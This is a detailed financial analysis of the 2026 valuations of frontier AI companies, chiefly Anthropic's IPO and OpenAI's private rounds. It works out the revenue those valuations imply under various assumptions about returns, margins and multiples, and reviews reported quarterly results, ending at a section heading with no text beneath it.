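# The revenue that frontier AI company valuations require, and how it affects releases, products and safety

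## The companies, their valuations and the basic financial terms

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet) and xAI (owned by the rocket company SpaceX). Training and running these models takes a great deal of computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay for much of it with investors' money. By early December 2026, investors valued each of the two at more than a trillion dollars. Anthropic, whose accounts are public, makes a loss. These valuations therefore make sense only if sales, and eventually profits, grow many times over. The need for this growth may influence when the companies release models, how they design products and how much they spend on safety.

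### How investors set a valuation

A company's valuation is the price investors pay per share multiplied by its total number of shares. Investors buy only a small fraction of those shares, so nobody pays the full amount.

A private company sells shares in funding rounds, issuing new ones to a limited group of investors at a negotiated price. That price stands until the next round, whatever happens in between. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a round of $65 billion at a "post-money" valuation of $965 billion, which includes the new cash. The investors therefore valued the existing business at $900 billion (the "pre-money" valuation) and got just under 7% of the company. News reports use the two kinds of figure interchangeably. Investors in private rounds also often get rights that ordinary shares lack, such as first claim on the money if someone buys the company, so applying their price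 to every share can overstate the company's value.

Anybody can buy shares on a stock market, and the price changes with every trade. A company joins the market through an initial public offering (IPO). It files a prospectus, which sets out its accounts and risks, with the US securities regulator. Its banks collect orders from large investors, the company and the banks agree on an offer price, and trading begins. Only a small part of the company is sold in the IPO. Anthropic's November IPO covered 1.127 billion shares, or 6% to 9% of the company, depending on how its shares are counted.

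The difference between the two systems was easy to see on 4 December 2026, when reports spread that OpenAI was falling behind its internal revenue target for the fourth quarter. *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026), a summary of the day's trading by the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, names those reports as the direct trigger for a sell-off in which the Nasdaq Composite lost 2.37% and an index of chip makers lost 6.4%. OpenAI has no traded shares, so its valuation did not move. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by almost 8%, though the reports about OpenAI were not the only cause, because Nvidia also confirmed that it would file its quarterly accounts late. Anthropic's shares rose by 4%.

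### Run rate, margin, required return and profit multiple

Suppose a company that sells bookkeeping software had $2 million in sales in November. Its run rate is twelve times that, or $24 million a year. Its actual sales over the past twelve months were only $15 million, because it had far fewer customers last winter. For a growing company, the run rate is more current and more flattering than the past year's sales, and a single good month inflates it. If $500,000 of November's sales went through an online shop that keeps a fifth of each sale, the company could report either $2 million (gross revenue) or $1.9 million (net revenue) for the month.

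The company keeps 25 cents of every dollar of sales after operating costs and tax, but before any interest on its debts, so its after-tax operating margin is 25%. At the current run rate, it would make $6 million of profit in a year. If investors value the company at $120 million, which is 20 times that profit, its profit multiple is 20.

Those investors could have put their money somewhere safer, so they want compensation for the risk. Suppose their required return, which the company would call its cost of capital, is 10% a year. If the company pays no dividends, it has to be worth $132 million after one year and about $193 million after five to give them that return.

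If somebody offered $600 million for the same company, they would be paying a hundred times its profit. That could be a sensible offer or a terrible one, depending on future profits that can't be known from today's accounts. If profit grows tenfold, the buyer will have paid ten times the later profit, which is cheap. The further away the profits are, the more the price depends on the return investors require. A profit of $100 that arrives in ten years is worth about $39 today to an investor who requires 10% a year, and $32 to one who requires 12%. If the profit arrives next year, the difference is less than $2. Shares in young, fast-growing companies therefore tend to fall most when interest rates rise and safe investments pay more.

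Anthropic's valuation can't be meaningfully expressed as a multiple of profit because the company has no profit. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, most of it due to how the company accounts for its convertible notes (debt that its holders can exchange for shares). People instead compare the price with sales, and the multiple depends heavily on which revenue figure they use. *Anthropic Shares Plunge Over 9% After Record IPO Debut* (Free Press Journal, 2026) puts the valuation at roughly 40 times annual sales. The offer price values the company at less than 19 times its October revenue run rate of about $81 billion. The 40-times figure presumably uses sales over the past year, when the company was much smaller.

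### Anthropic's valuation and the autumn fall in AI stocks

In February 2026 a private round valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Three months later its valuation was $965 billion, and by September news outlets were writing about an IPO at $2 trillion, a price no investor had paid.

AI stocks then fell, and from 6 October to 20 November Nvidia's shares lost 47.5%, the Nasdaq Composite 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6%, according to Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. Several events contributed, though nobody can say how much each did. In early October the *Financial Times* put OpenAI's run rate at $50 billion, much less than investors had believed, and AI stocks dropped. In November the Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, describes investors' fear of stricter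 regulation and more scrutiny of data centres, as well as turmoil at Nvidia, whose board was investigating its chief executive. Reuters' *Anthropic hits $2 trillion market value in IPO debut; major indexes fall* (2026) also mentions worries about higher interest rates, which lower valuations by raising the return investors require.

Anthropic's growth slowed and its costs jumped in the third quarter, but its run rate still rose from about $71 billion in late September to $81 billion at the end of October. Over the same weeks, talk of a $2 trillion valuation was replaced by an official range of $70 to $78 a share, which valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion. One shareholder reportedly suggested a valuation closer to $1 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

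Demand was stronger than that. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced the shares at $83, above the range, and raised the number on offer from 825 million to 980 million. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The sale came to about $93.5 billion, including the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the offer price. Some of them sell chips or computing capacity to AI companies, so they had reasons to invest beyond the likely gain on the shares.

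Anthropic's shares first traded on 19 November at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). They closed that day at $97.17 and fell another 8.77% the next day, to $88.65, according to webindia123's *Anthropic shares fall nearly 9% to USD 88.65* (2026). MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) puts their lowest price at $73.85, well under the offer price. They then recovered, and on 30 November they rose almost 16% to close at $106.45, according to *美股收评：三大指数集体收涨，Anthropic涨近16%*, a market report from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体.

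Reports of Anthropic's closing share price on 4 December conflict, but the best estimate is about $126. At 9:47 that morning, New York time, the shares stood at $114.44, down 5.45%, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*, so the previous close was about $121. 东方财富网's *周五热门美股、中概股收盘一览* (2026), a list of closing price changes on a Chinese financial portal, gives a gain of 4.10% for the day, which brings the price to about $126. 每日经济新闻 also reports a gain of "more than 4%". Some reports give the 4 December close as $91.88, with a gain of 10.98%, but that gain is from 27 November, as recorded in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026).

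The reported market values disagree even more than the prices do. On 3 December, *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (每日经济新闻, 2026) gave a market value of $1.57 trillion at a share price of $118.86, while *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (ABC Bourse, 2026) gave almost $2.2 trillion at $122.14. Dividing value by price gives 13.2 billion shares in the first case and 18 billion in the second. The IPO range also implies 18 billion, and that was a "fully diluted" count, which includes shares that employees and lenders can still claim through options and convertible debt. The smaller count presumably leaves those shares out, and *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* (Cirrone and Chu, 2026) seems to use a count similar to the smaller one.

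At $126 a share, Anthropic was worth about $2.3 trillion fully diluted on 4 December, or $1.7 trillion on the smaller share count. The fully diluted figure is the better basis for calculating how much revenue the price requires, since everyone with a claim on shares has a claim on the profits. The shares rose by about 70% in roughly two weeks, from the November low to the 4 December close, and the revenue needed to justify the price rose in proportion.

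### OpenAI, and the companies whose AI has no separate price

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. By the end of September it was in early talks to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion before the new money, according to *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026). On 6 November investors reportedly wired $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with up to $9 billion more to follow. MarketWatch, citing the *Financial Times*, reported on 1 December that OpenAI had struggled to close the round and had cut its target to $20 billion. The two accounts are consistent, since the $11 billion received and the $9 billion still to be raised add up to the new target, but both rely on unnamed sources.

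OpenAI's valuation rose by almost half between March and November, during a sell-off. But the buyers of the first $11 billion got less than 1% of the company, and such a small sale is weak evidence of what the rest would sell for.

xAI is harder to value separately because it is part of SpaceX, which is known mostly for rockets, and has no market price of its own. SpaceX's June IPO valued the whole company at $1.77 trillion, and its first trade valued it at $1.96 trillion. Separating out xAI's value may become harder still, because 钛媒体 reported at the start of December that SpaceX and the car maker Tesla were close to a merger. The same problem is larger for Google and Meta, which have huge search and social media businesses alongside their AI work.

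One could estimate the value of a large company's AI business by subtracting the value of its other businesses from its market value. Suppose a company trades at $4 trillion, and analysts value everything except AI at $3.2 to $3.6 trillion. The AI business is then worth $400 billion to $800 billion, so a disagreement of about 6% either way over the other businesses makes the high estimate for AI twice the low one. The businesses are also hard to separate, because better AI helps to sell search advertising. Google and Meta can also pay for AI out of existing profits, so their AI sales need not justify the share price on their own. Anthropic and OpenAI have no large non-AI business, so their valuations are easier to relate to AI revenue.

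| Company | Date (2026) | Event | Valuation | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February | Private round | $380 billion | New money included |
| Anthropic | 28 May | Private round | $965 billion | $65 billion of new money included |
| Anthropic | 10 November | IPO range, $70–78 a share | Up to $1.4 trillion | Fully diluted |
| Anthropic | 18 November | IPO price, $83 | About $1.5 trillion | Fully diluted |
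| Anthropic | 19 November | First trade, $111.50 | About $2 trillion | Fully diluted |
| Anthropic | 4 December | Close, about $126 | About $2.3 trillion | Fully diluted; $1.7 trillion on the smaller count |
| OpenAI | March | Private round | $852 billion | $122 billion of new money included |
| OpenAI | Late September | Talks only | About $1.4 trillion | Before new money |
| OpenAI | 6 November | First part of a private round | $1.25 trillion | Reported by unnamed sources |
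| SpaceX | June | IPO price | $1.77 trillion | Whole company, rockets included |

### Deployment pressure

If revenue falls short of what a valuation requires, the people who bought at that valuation lose money, and the company finds it harder to raise more. The company also has to pay some bills regardless of its revenue. Under a take-or-pay contract, for example, it owes the supplier for computing capacity even if the capacity goes unused. These pressures give managers a reason to sell more and to sell it sooner.

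Deployment pressure is financial pressure to release models sooner, more widely or with fewer safeguards than the company would otherwise choose. It is hard to detect because nobody can observe what the company would have chosen with less demanding investors.

At the end of September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would not go public in 2026 because he wanted to make some decisions "without the pressure of being a newly public company", as Dina reports. He was acknowledging unusually directly that a stock market listing can affect a company's decisions. But this was also a convenient reason to give for postponing an IPO, and that same week OpenAI was asking for $30 billion from private investors, who have expectations of their own.

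The first question is how much yearly revenue these companies must reach, and by when, for investors to earn the required return at these valuations. This can be calculated from assumptions about margins and multiples. The second question is how that requirement, the implied revenue, affects decisions about releases, products and safety. The size of the implied revenue proves little about its effects by itself, since a company may also release a model quickly because a rival has just launched one or because its researchers think the model is ready.

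## Calculating the revenue a valuation requires

Investors don't publish the revenue they expect from Anthropic or OpenAI in the 2030s, but anyone can work backwards from a valuation to the revenue that would make it pay off. This takes four assumptions: the return investors require, the number of years until the company matures, its after-tax operating margin by then, and the multiple of profit that buyers will pay for it.

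### Deriving the formula

Suppose investors pay V for all of a company's shares and require a return of r a year. If the company pays no dividends, the shares have to be worth V × (1 + r)^n after n years.

By year n the company has matured, which means that its growth has slowed and buyers value it at an ordinary profit multiple, k. Its yearly after-tax operating profit is its revenue, R, times its margin, m, so its shares are worth R × m × k. Investors earn exactly their required return if

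R × m × k = V × (1 + r)^n

Dividing both sides by m × k gives the implied revenue:

R = V × (1 + r)^n ÷ (m × k)

The bookkeeping software company valued at $120 million, for example, has to be worth about $193 million in five years. If buyers still pay 20 times its profit then, it will need a profit of $9.7 million, which requires revenue of $38.7 million at its 25% margin.

The multiple depends partly on the return investors require, r. If a company pays out all its profit, and that profit grows by g a year forever, its shares are worth 1 ÷ (r − g) times the coming year's profit. With a required return of 10% and growth of 3%, a little more than inflation, the multiple is about 14. If investors later accept 7%, because the company has become safer or interest rates have fallen, the multiple rises to 25.

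### Damodaran's $2 trillion example

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, did this calculation for Anthropic in August 2026, when the rumoured IPO valuation was $2 trillion. In his slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (Damodaran, 2026), he assumed a required return of 10% and an after-tax operating margin of 30%, which he regards as the margin of a company that can charge premium prices. With those assumptions, Anthropic would need revenue of close to $1.2 trillion if the AI market matures in ten years, and close to $2 trillion if it takes fifteen.

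The multiple follows from these figures. At 10% a year, $2 trillion grows to $5.19 trillion in ten years. Revenue of $1.2 trillion at a 30% margin gives a profit of $360 billion, so the multiple is 14.4. Over fifteen years, the $2 trillion grows to $8.35 trillion, which is 13.9 times the profit on $2 trillion of revenue. Both revenue figures are rounded, and a multiple of 14.4 fits both well enough, since it gives revenue of $1.93 trillion for the fifteen-year case.

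The extra five years give the company more time to grow, but they also raise the required revenue by about 60%, because investors wait longer to be paid and want a return of 10% a year, compounded.

New Constructs, a stock research firm, did a similar calculation in October and got three times the revenue. It found that Anthropic would need $3.6 trillion of revenue in 2035 to justify a $2 trillion valuation, according to *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026). The required profit, $358 billion, is almost the same as in Damodaran's example. The revenue is higher because New Constructs assumed a lower after-tax margin than Damodaran did, 10%.

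### The requirement for Anthropic and OpenAI

With Damodaran's assumptions, a ten-year wait and a multiple of 14.4, the formula gives a required revenue of roughly 60% of the valuation. At its IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic needs about $0.9 trillion in annual revenue by 2036. OpenAI, at $1.25 trillion, needs about $0.75 trillion. Anthropic's share price on 4 December valued it at about $2.3 trillion, which requires about $1.4 trillion.

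The results below, in trillions of dollars a year, show how much they depend on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Anthropic at $1.5 trillion | Anthropic at $2.3 trillion | OpenAI at $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case: 10% return, ten years, 30% margin, multiple of 14.4 | 0.90 | 1.38 | 0.75 |
| Five years | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Fifteen years | 1.45 | 2.22 | 1.21 |
| 12% return | 1.08 | 1.65 | 0.90 |
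| 15% return | 1.40 | 2.15 | 1.17 |
| 20% margin | 1.35 | 2.07 | 1.13 |
| 15% margin | 1.80 | 2.76 | 1.50 |
| 10% margin | 2.70 | 4.14 | 2.25 |
| Multiple of 25 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 15% margin and 15% return | 2.81 | 4.31 | 2.34 |
| 40% margin and multiple of 25 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

The margin is probably the least certain of these inputs. At a tax rate of 25%, keeping 30% of revenue after tax means keeping 40% before tax, so the company's total costs can't exceed 60% of revenue. Anthropic is far from that. *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value* (Duprey, 2026) reports that its revenue over the past twelve months was $35.28 billion, with $7.85 billion left as gross profit after the direct costs of serving customers. That is a gross margin of 22%, before most spending on research, sales and administration. But computing costs have fallen from more than 250% of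 quarterly revenue to 48%, according to *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026). They would have to fall further for Anthropic to reach a 40% margin before tax, because 48% leaves only 12% of revenue for all other costs.

PitchBook (2026), a private-markets data company, listed five things investors would need to know to justify Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, including its gross margin. It also noted that the margin depends on the mix of products and customers. A company that earns most of its revenue from low-margin sales needs much more revenue to justify the same valuation.

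A required return of 10% may be too low for Anthropic. Ten-year US government bonds yielded 4.92% on 23 November, and about five percentage points more isn't much for the risk of owning a young company with large losses. The 15% rows may also understate the revenue Anthropic needs. They keep the multiple at 14.4, which makes sense only if investors see Anthropic as much safer by 2036. If investors still wanted 15% then and expected 3% growth, they would pay only about 8 times its profit, and a $1.5 trillion valuation would require revenue of $2.4 trillion.

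A higher multiple of 25 lowers the revenue required in 2036. It is plausible if interest rates fall, or if Anthropic is still growing quickly that year. In the second case, the company hasn't really matured, and part of the required revenue has only moved to later years.

### Comparison with today's largest companies and the world economy

Amazon and Walmart, the two largest companies in the world by revenue, each take in a little over $700 billion a year. Anthropic's IPO valuation required annual revenue of $0.9 trillion in 2036 dollars. With inflation of 2.5% a year, that would be about $0.7 trillion in today's money, or roughly Amazon's current revenue. The 4 December price requires about one and a half times Amazon's current revenue.

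Anthropic's required profit is harder to match than its required revenue, because retailers keep only a small part of their sales as profit. In the base case, Anthropic would need to make an after-tax operating profit of $270 billion at the IPO valuation and $414 billion at the December valuation. New Constructs estimates that over the past year Nvidia made $184 billion by the same measure and Apple made $136 billion.

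Dina's report also implies that Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle had combined revenue of about $2.6 trillion over the past year. Anthropic at its December price and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion would together need $2.1 trillion in revenue, about four-fifths of that.

These sums look less extreme when compared with the world economy. World output is over $120 trillion a year, so $2.1 trillion is less than 2% of it. If output grows by 5% a year, including inflation, the share would be about 1% in 2036. The comparison is loose because output counts only the value each company adds, while revenue also includes what the company pays its suppliers.

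In his August slides, Damodaran made the same calculation for the whole AI industry. He put the combined value of all AI businesses at $5 trillion, which he called probably conservative, and assumed an average operating margin of 20%, since most of them won't be able to charge premium prices. The industry would then need yearly revenue of $5 trillion after ten years, or more than $8 trillion after fifteen. At a required return of 10%, this implies a multiple of about 13, a little lower than in the Anthropic example. Five trillion dollars is about 4% of today's world output and nearly twice the current yearly sales of those seven technology giants across all their products.

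A large revenue requirement for the industry makes some stories hard to believe, though it doesn't prove that the valuations are wrong. SpaceX's bankers estimated xAI's potential market at $22 trillion a year, about 18% of today's world output. Damodaran called this "more hallucination than estimate".

### Shares, cash, leases and tax

The formula is simple, so most mistakes come from wrong inputs. Using the wrong share count can cut the answer by more than half. Duprey explains that data providers list only Anthropic's 7.73 billion Class A shares, omitting 5.64 billion Class N shares, which generally carry no vote. At the offer price of $83, the company was worth $640 billion counting only Class A shares, which required revenue of $0.39 trillion; $1.1 trillion counting both classes, which required $0.67 trillion; or $1.5 trillion counting the fully diluted 18 billion shares, which required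 $0.90 trillion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) gave a maximum valuation of $1.02 trillion for the offering, while other outlets gave up to $1.4 trillion.

Issuing new shares also raises the revenue a valuation requires. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares and sell new ones to raise money. If this adds 3% to Anthropic's share count every year, today's shareholders will own 74% of the company in ten years. For them to earn 10% a year, the company must by then be worth a third more than the formula assumes, which raises the required revenue at the IPO valuation from $0.90 trillion to $1.21 trillion. The money from share sales may help the company reach that revenue, but it doesn't lower the requirement.

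Cash, by contrast, lowers the required revenue, because a buyer of the shares also buys part of the company's bank balance. *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026), an analysis of the prospectus, puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $131.7 billion at the end of June. The IPO and the private sale alongside it brought in another $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). If Anthropic could keep all of this, investors buying at a $1.5 trillion valuation would be paying about $1.25 trillion for the business itself, which would need revenue of $0.75 trillion. But Anthropic raised the money to spend, largely on computing. Cash spent covering losses will be gone by 2036, so the calculation should subtract only the cash that the company won't need.

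In New Constructs' most pessimistic scenario, Anthropic makes $89 billion of after-tax operating profit in 2035 but is worth only $144 billion today. The simple formula, run in reverse from that profit with a 10% return, a nine-year wait and a multiple of 14.4, gives a value of more than $500 billion. Most of the gap presumably comes from losses and investment in the years before 2035, which the formula ignores.

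Leases are easy to count twice or leave out. A long lease on a data centre is in effect a debt. Suppose Anthropic has $200 billion of such obligations in 2036, and its accounts treat part of the payments as interest, which doesn't reduce operating profit. The business then has to be worth $200 billion more than its shares, which takes another $46 billion of revenue in the base case. If the accounts instead treat the full rent as an operating cost, the rent has already reduced the margin, and the lease obligations shouldn't be added. Convertible debt can also be counted twice. An analyst who uses the fully diluted share count has already turned the debt into shares and shouldn't also subtract it as debt.

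The formula uses operating margin after tax, but companies and journalists usually quote it before tax. At a 25% tax rate, a margin of 30% before tax is 22.5% after it. Using the pre-tax figure in the formula would put the revenue Anthropic needs at $0.9 trillion instead of $1.2 trillion.

### The chance of failure

The 10% return that investors require is an average over good and bad outcomes, so the $0.9 trillion of revenue calculated from it is a kind of average too. Investors can therefore pay $1.5 trillion for Anthropic without believing that $0.9 trillion is the most likely outcome.

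Suppose Anthropic has a 50% chance of success, and its shares become worthless if it fails. The shares still have to be worth $3.9 trillion on average in ten years, so they have to be worth $7.8 trillion if the company succeeds. With the same margin and multiple, this takes $1.8 trillion of revenue, twice as much as before. For any chance of success p, the formula becomes

R = V × (1 + r)^n ÷ (p × m × k)

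At a 75% chance of success the requirement is $1.2 trillion, and at 25% it is $3.6 trillion.

An investor can get the same result by leaving out p and demanding a higher return. Over ten years, allowing for a 50% chance of losing everything has the same effect as raising the required annual return from 10% to about 18%. Venture capitalists who demand 20% or 30% a year have usually allowed for failures already, so dividing by p as well would count the risk twice.

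Failure seldom leaves shareholders with nothing. If the bad outcome is a company with $0.2 trillion of revenue and the usual margin, the good outcome has to bring in $1.6 trillion. In practice the margin would probably be lower in the bad outcome, so the requirement has to be met by average profit rather than average revenue. For example, equal chances of $1.2 trillion at a 40% margin and $0.3 trillion at a 20% margin give an average profit of $270 billion, which is what the IPO valuation requires, although the average revenue is only $0.75 trillion. Nearly all of that average profit comes from the better outcome, as is typical of investments in young companies.

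Adding up the revenue that Anthropic and OpenAI would each need if they succeeded can overstate what the whole market has to provide. If only one of them can succeed, customers would never have to buy $1.8 trillion of AI from one and $1.5 trillion from the other in the same year. An investor can own both companies while accepting that one will fail.

### Damodaran's October valuation

In August Damodaran had only asked what a rumoured price would require. On 28 October, two days after Anthropic filed its prospectus, he published an estimate of what the company was worth. Estimating value takes more work because it means forecasting revenue, margins and investment year by year, then discounting the resulting cash flows to today.

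He arrived at $1.48 trillion, almost exactly the valuation at which Anthropic sold shares three weeks later. *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese news report on his post, gives the main inputs: revenue close to $1 trillion by 2036, an operating margin of 27.5%, a cost of capital of 9.74%, and $3 of additional sales for every dollar invested. At that sales-to-investment ratio, growing revenue from about $35 billion to $1 trillion takes about $320 billion of investment, which the simple formula leaves out.

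The formula still comes close to Damodaran's result. With his valuation and cost of capital, and a multiple of 14.4, it gives revenue of $0.95 trillion if his 27.5% margin is after tax, or $1.26 trillion if it is before tax, as is usual in such models. Cash could explain part of the difference between the higher figure and his. He credits Anthropic with $114 billion in cash and expected the IPO to add about $100 billion.

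His forecasts for 2036 revenue ranged from $0.2 trillion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best. On the base assumptions, those would justify valuations today of about $0.3 trillion and $2.5 trillion. The low valuation is generous, because a company that sold so much less than planned would be unlikely to earn a 30% margin. The 4 December price of $2.3 trillion required revenue of about $1.4 trillion, so a buyer who accepted his range would need a result close to the best case he had considered five weeks earlier. He could be too cautious, and investors have had some good news since he made the forecasts.

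Damodaran didn't expect his estimate to determine the IPO price. A week earlier, he had argued that investors would price Anthropic and OpenAI by comparing them with other companies on measures such as the run rate. In August, Reuters reported that the bankers were considering three companies as comparisons. The software company Palantir traded at 53 times its expected revenue for the year, while SpaceX and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare both traded at 41.6 times. The report's headline tied the valuation to forecast 2028 revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion.

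Comparisons like these include an assumption about the distant future that can go unstated. In the base case, a mature company is worth 4.3 times its revenue (a 30% margin times a multiple of 14.4). If an investor pays 40 times revenue today, that ratio will fall by about nine-tenths as the company matures, so revenue must grow fast enough to offset the fall and still leave a return.

### Phalippou's objection

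Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, thinks such valuations can't be informative for a company like Anthropic. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), he values the company at under $1 billion and says he has no model to support this. That figure is hard to take literally, since Anthropic had more than a hundred times as much in cash, but his reasons are still worth addressing.

Phalippou's main point is that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics. It may be possible to forecast a mature electricity company's future cash. Anthropic's is harder to forecast because its main product didn't exist in its current form a few years ago, and the technological lead in its industry can pass to another company within months. Phalippou accepts that Anthropic might earn enough to justify $1.4 trillion, or much more, but he doubts that anybody has the evidence to attach meaningful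 probabilities to these outcomes.

He also doubts that Anthropic can keep high margins. In March 2026 the four leading companies on Arena, a ranking of AI models, were within 22 points of each other, from Anthropic at 1,503 to OpenAI at 1,481. Users can export what Claude has learned about them and give it to a competitor. Chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers may end up with much of the profit, and Anthropic has committed to spending about $900.9 billion on computing and infrastructure over the coming decades.

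Armstrong reports that, according to the prospectus, models released in the six months to the end of September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. He compares the business to Hollywood, where a studio depends on its next film. If a new generation of models replaces the last every six months, about twenty will come and go before 2036, so the models that would have to earn the required $0.9 trillion don't exist yet.

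The share price is another reason for doubt. Its rise from the November low to the 4 December close raised Anthropic's implied revenue for 2036 from about $0.8 trillion to $1.4 trillion. It's unlikely that anyone learned enough about 2036 in those two weeks to justify such a large change.

Most of this criticism applies to forecasts of Anthropic's value, including Damodaran's, and much less to calculating the revenue a price requires. That calculation only shows how much revenue the company needs if, for example, investors want a 10% return and the margin is 30%, so it requires no probabilities. Phalippou approves of a very similar method in private equity, where a buyer sets a target return, calculates the highest price consistent with it, and can later check the investment against the plan.

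He calculates that at 25 times earnings, a $1.4 trillion valuation requires a yearly profit of $56 billion, or $280 billion of revenue at a 20% margin. But he leaves out the return that investors require while they wait. If they want 10% a year and the company takes ten years to reach the required revenue, it needs $726 billion at the same multiple and margin. His figure is right only if the company reaches $280 billion almost at once, so his example makes the valuation look much easier to justify than it is.

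The formula also shows how much his doubts about competition and suppliers could matter. If rivals with equally good models drive Anthropic's after-tax margin down to 10%, it needs $2.7 trillion of revenue to justify its IPO valuation, more than the combined revenue of those seven technology giants. Someone who thinks this is likely has a strong reason not to buy the shares, and can explain it to someone who expects a margin of 30%. Their disagreement would be about the margin, which Anthropic's accounts will gradually reveal.

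Phalippou is mostly right about probabilities. Past companies offer some guidance, but not much. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were growing about as fast as any company of their size ever had, or faster. Technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely double it in a year, and both had grown much faster than that. This is good evidence that they are exceptional, but it also means there are very few earlier cases from which to estimate how quickly such growth fades. Damodaran wrote in August that his framework couldn't tell him whether Anthropic was worth $2 trillion, and that anyone convinced they knew what was coming was "either ignorant or arrogant".

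Some of the uncertainty should shrink soon, because a small difference in early growth has a large effect on the result. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) starts from revenue and calculates the return for someone who buys at a $2 trillion valuation. It assumes that after next year Anthropic grows as fast as Alphabet did in its best ten years, starting from $60 billion of revenue. If Anthropic takes in about $82 billion next year, the buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than on a government bond. If it takes in $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4% to 13.9%. The $82 billion figure extends the third quarter's slowdown and already looks too pessimistic, because Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion at the end of October and growth would have to stop almost completely. But buyers on 4 December bought at a valuation above $2 trillion, so they would earn less than these returns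 in either case.

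## Measuring what the companies earn now

How fast Anthropic and OpenAI have to grow depends on what they already earn, and published revenue figures differ by tens of billions of dollars. Some cover a whole quarter, while others are run rates, which annualize recent revenue. The two companies also count sales through partners differently.

### Revenue and operating profit

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it had to publish accounts before its IPO. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, and $11.6 billion of that came in the second quarter. An amended prospectus added third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). These interim accounts are unaudited.

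OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, so journalists rely on leaked documents and on people who have heard what it tells investors. Drawing on such sources, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third.

The table gives both companies' results in billions of dollars. The first-quarter figures are calculated from the later ones and the reported growth rates and margins.

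| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic adjusted operating result | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI adjusted operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | −0.6 | 5.7 | – |
| Second | 11.6 | +2.2 | 6.7 | −10.1 |
| Third | 17.0 | +2.5 | 10.0 | −10.9 |

Anthropic's "adjusted" results leave out the cost of the shares it gives its staff and non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. With those costs included, it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributes the loss mainly to $2.0 billion of donation charges and to $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. The adjusted third-quarter result is $3.0 billion better than the official one, so about $1 billion of the difference is presumably pay in shares,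 which is a real cost to existing shareholders.

OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, even on the adjusted measure. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives a quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion, presumably without the adjustments. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI has about $130 billion and expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year. At that rate, the money would last a little under three years.

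### Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but its operating loss was $693 million. An accounting charge on its convertible notes made up $72.4 billion of the net loss (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

Suppose a company borrows $100 million and lets the lenders take a million shares, worth $100 each at the time of the loan, instead of repayment. If the share price triples, the lenders' claim is worth $300 million, and the company records a $200 million loss because it owes something more valuable, even though it hasn't paid anyone. The better the company does, the larger this loss gets, until the lenders take their shares and the debt disappears.

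Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May, so the charge was very large. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) calculates that the business nevertheless brought in about $3.45 billion more cash than it used in the first half, after paying for equipment. In the third quarter, the same kind of charge accounted for $21.9 billion of a $23.3 billion net loss.

The charge reflects a cost to the other shareholders, because the lenders get shares worth far more than they lent, but the fully diluted share count already includes those shares.

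### How the companies calculate their run rates

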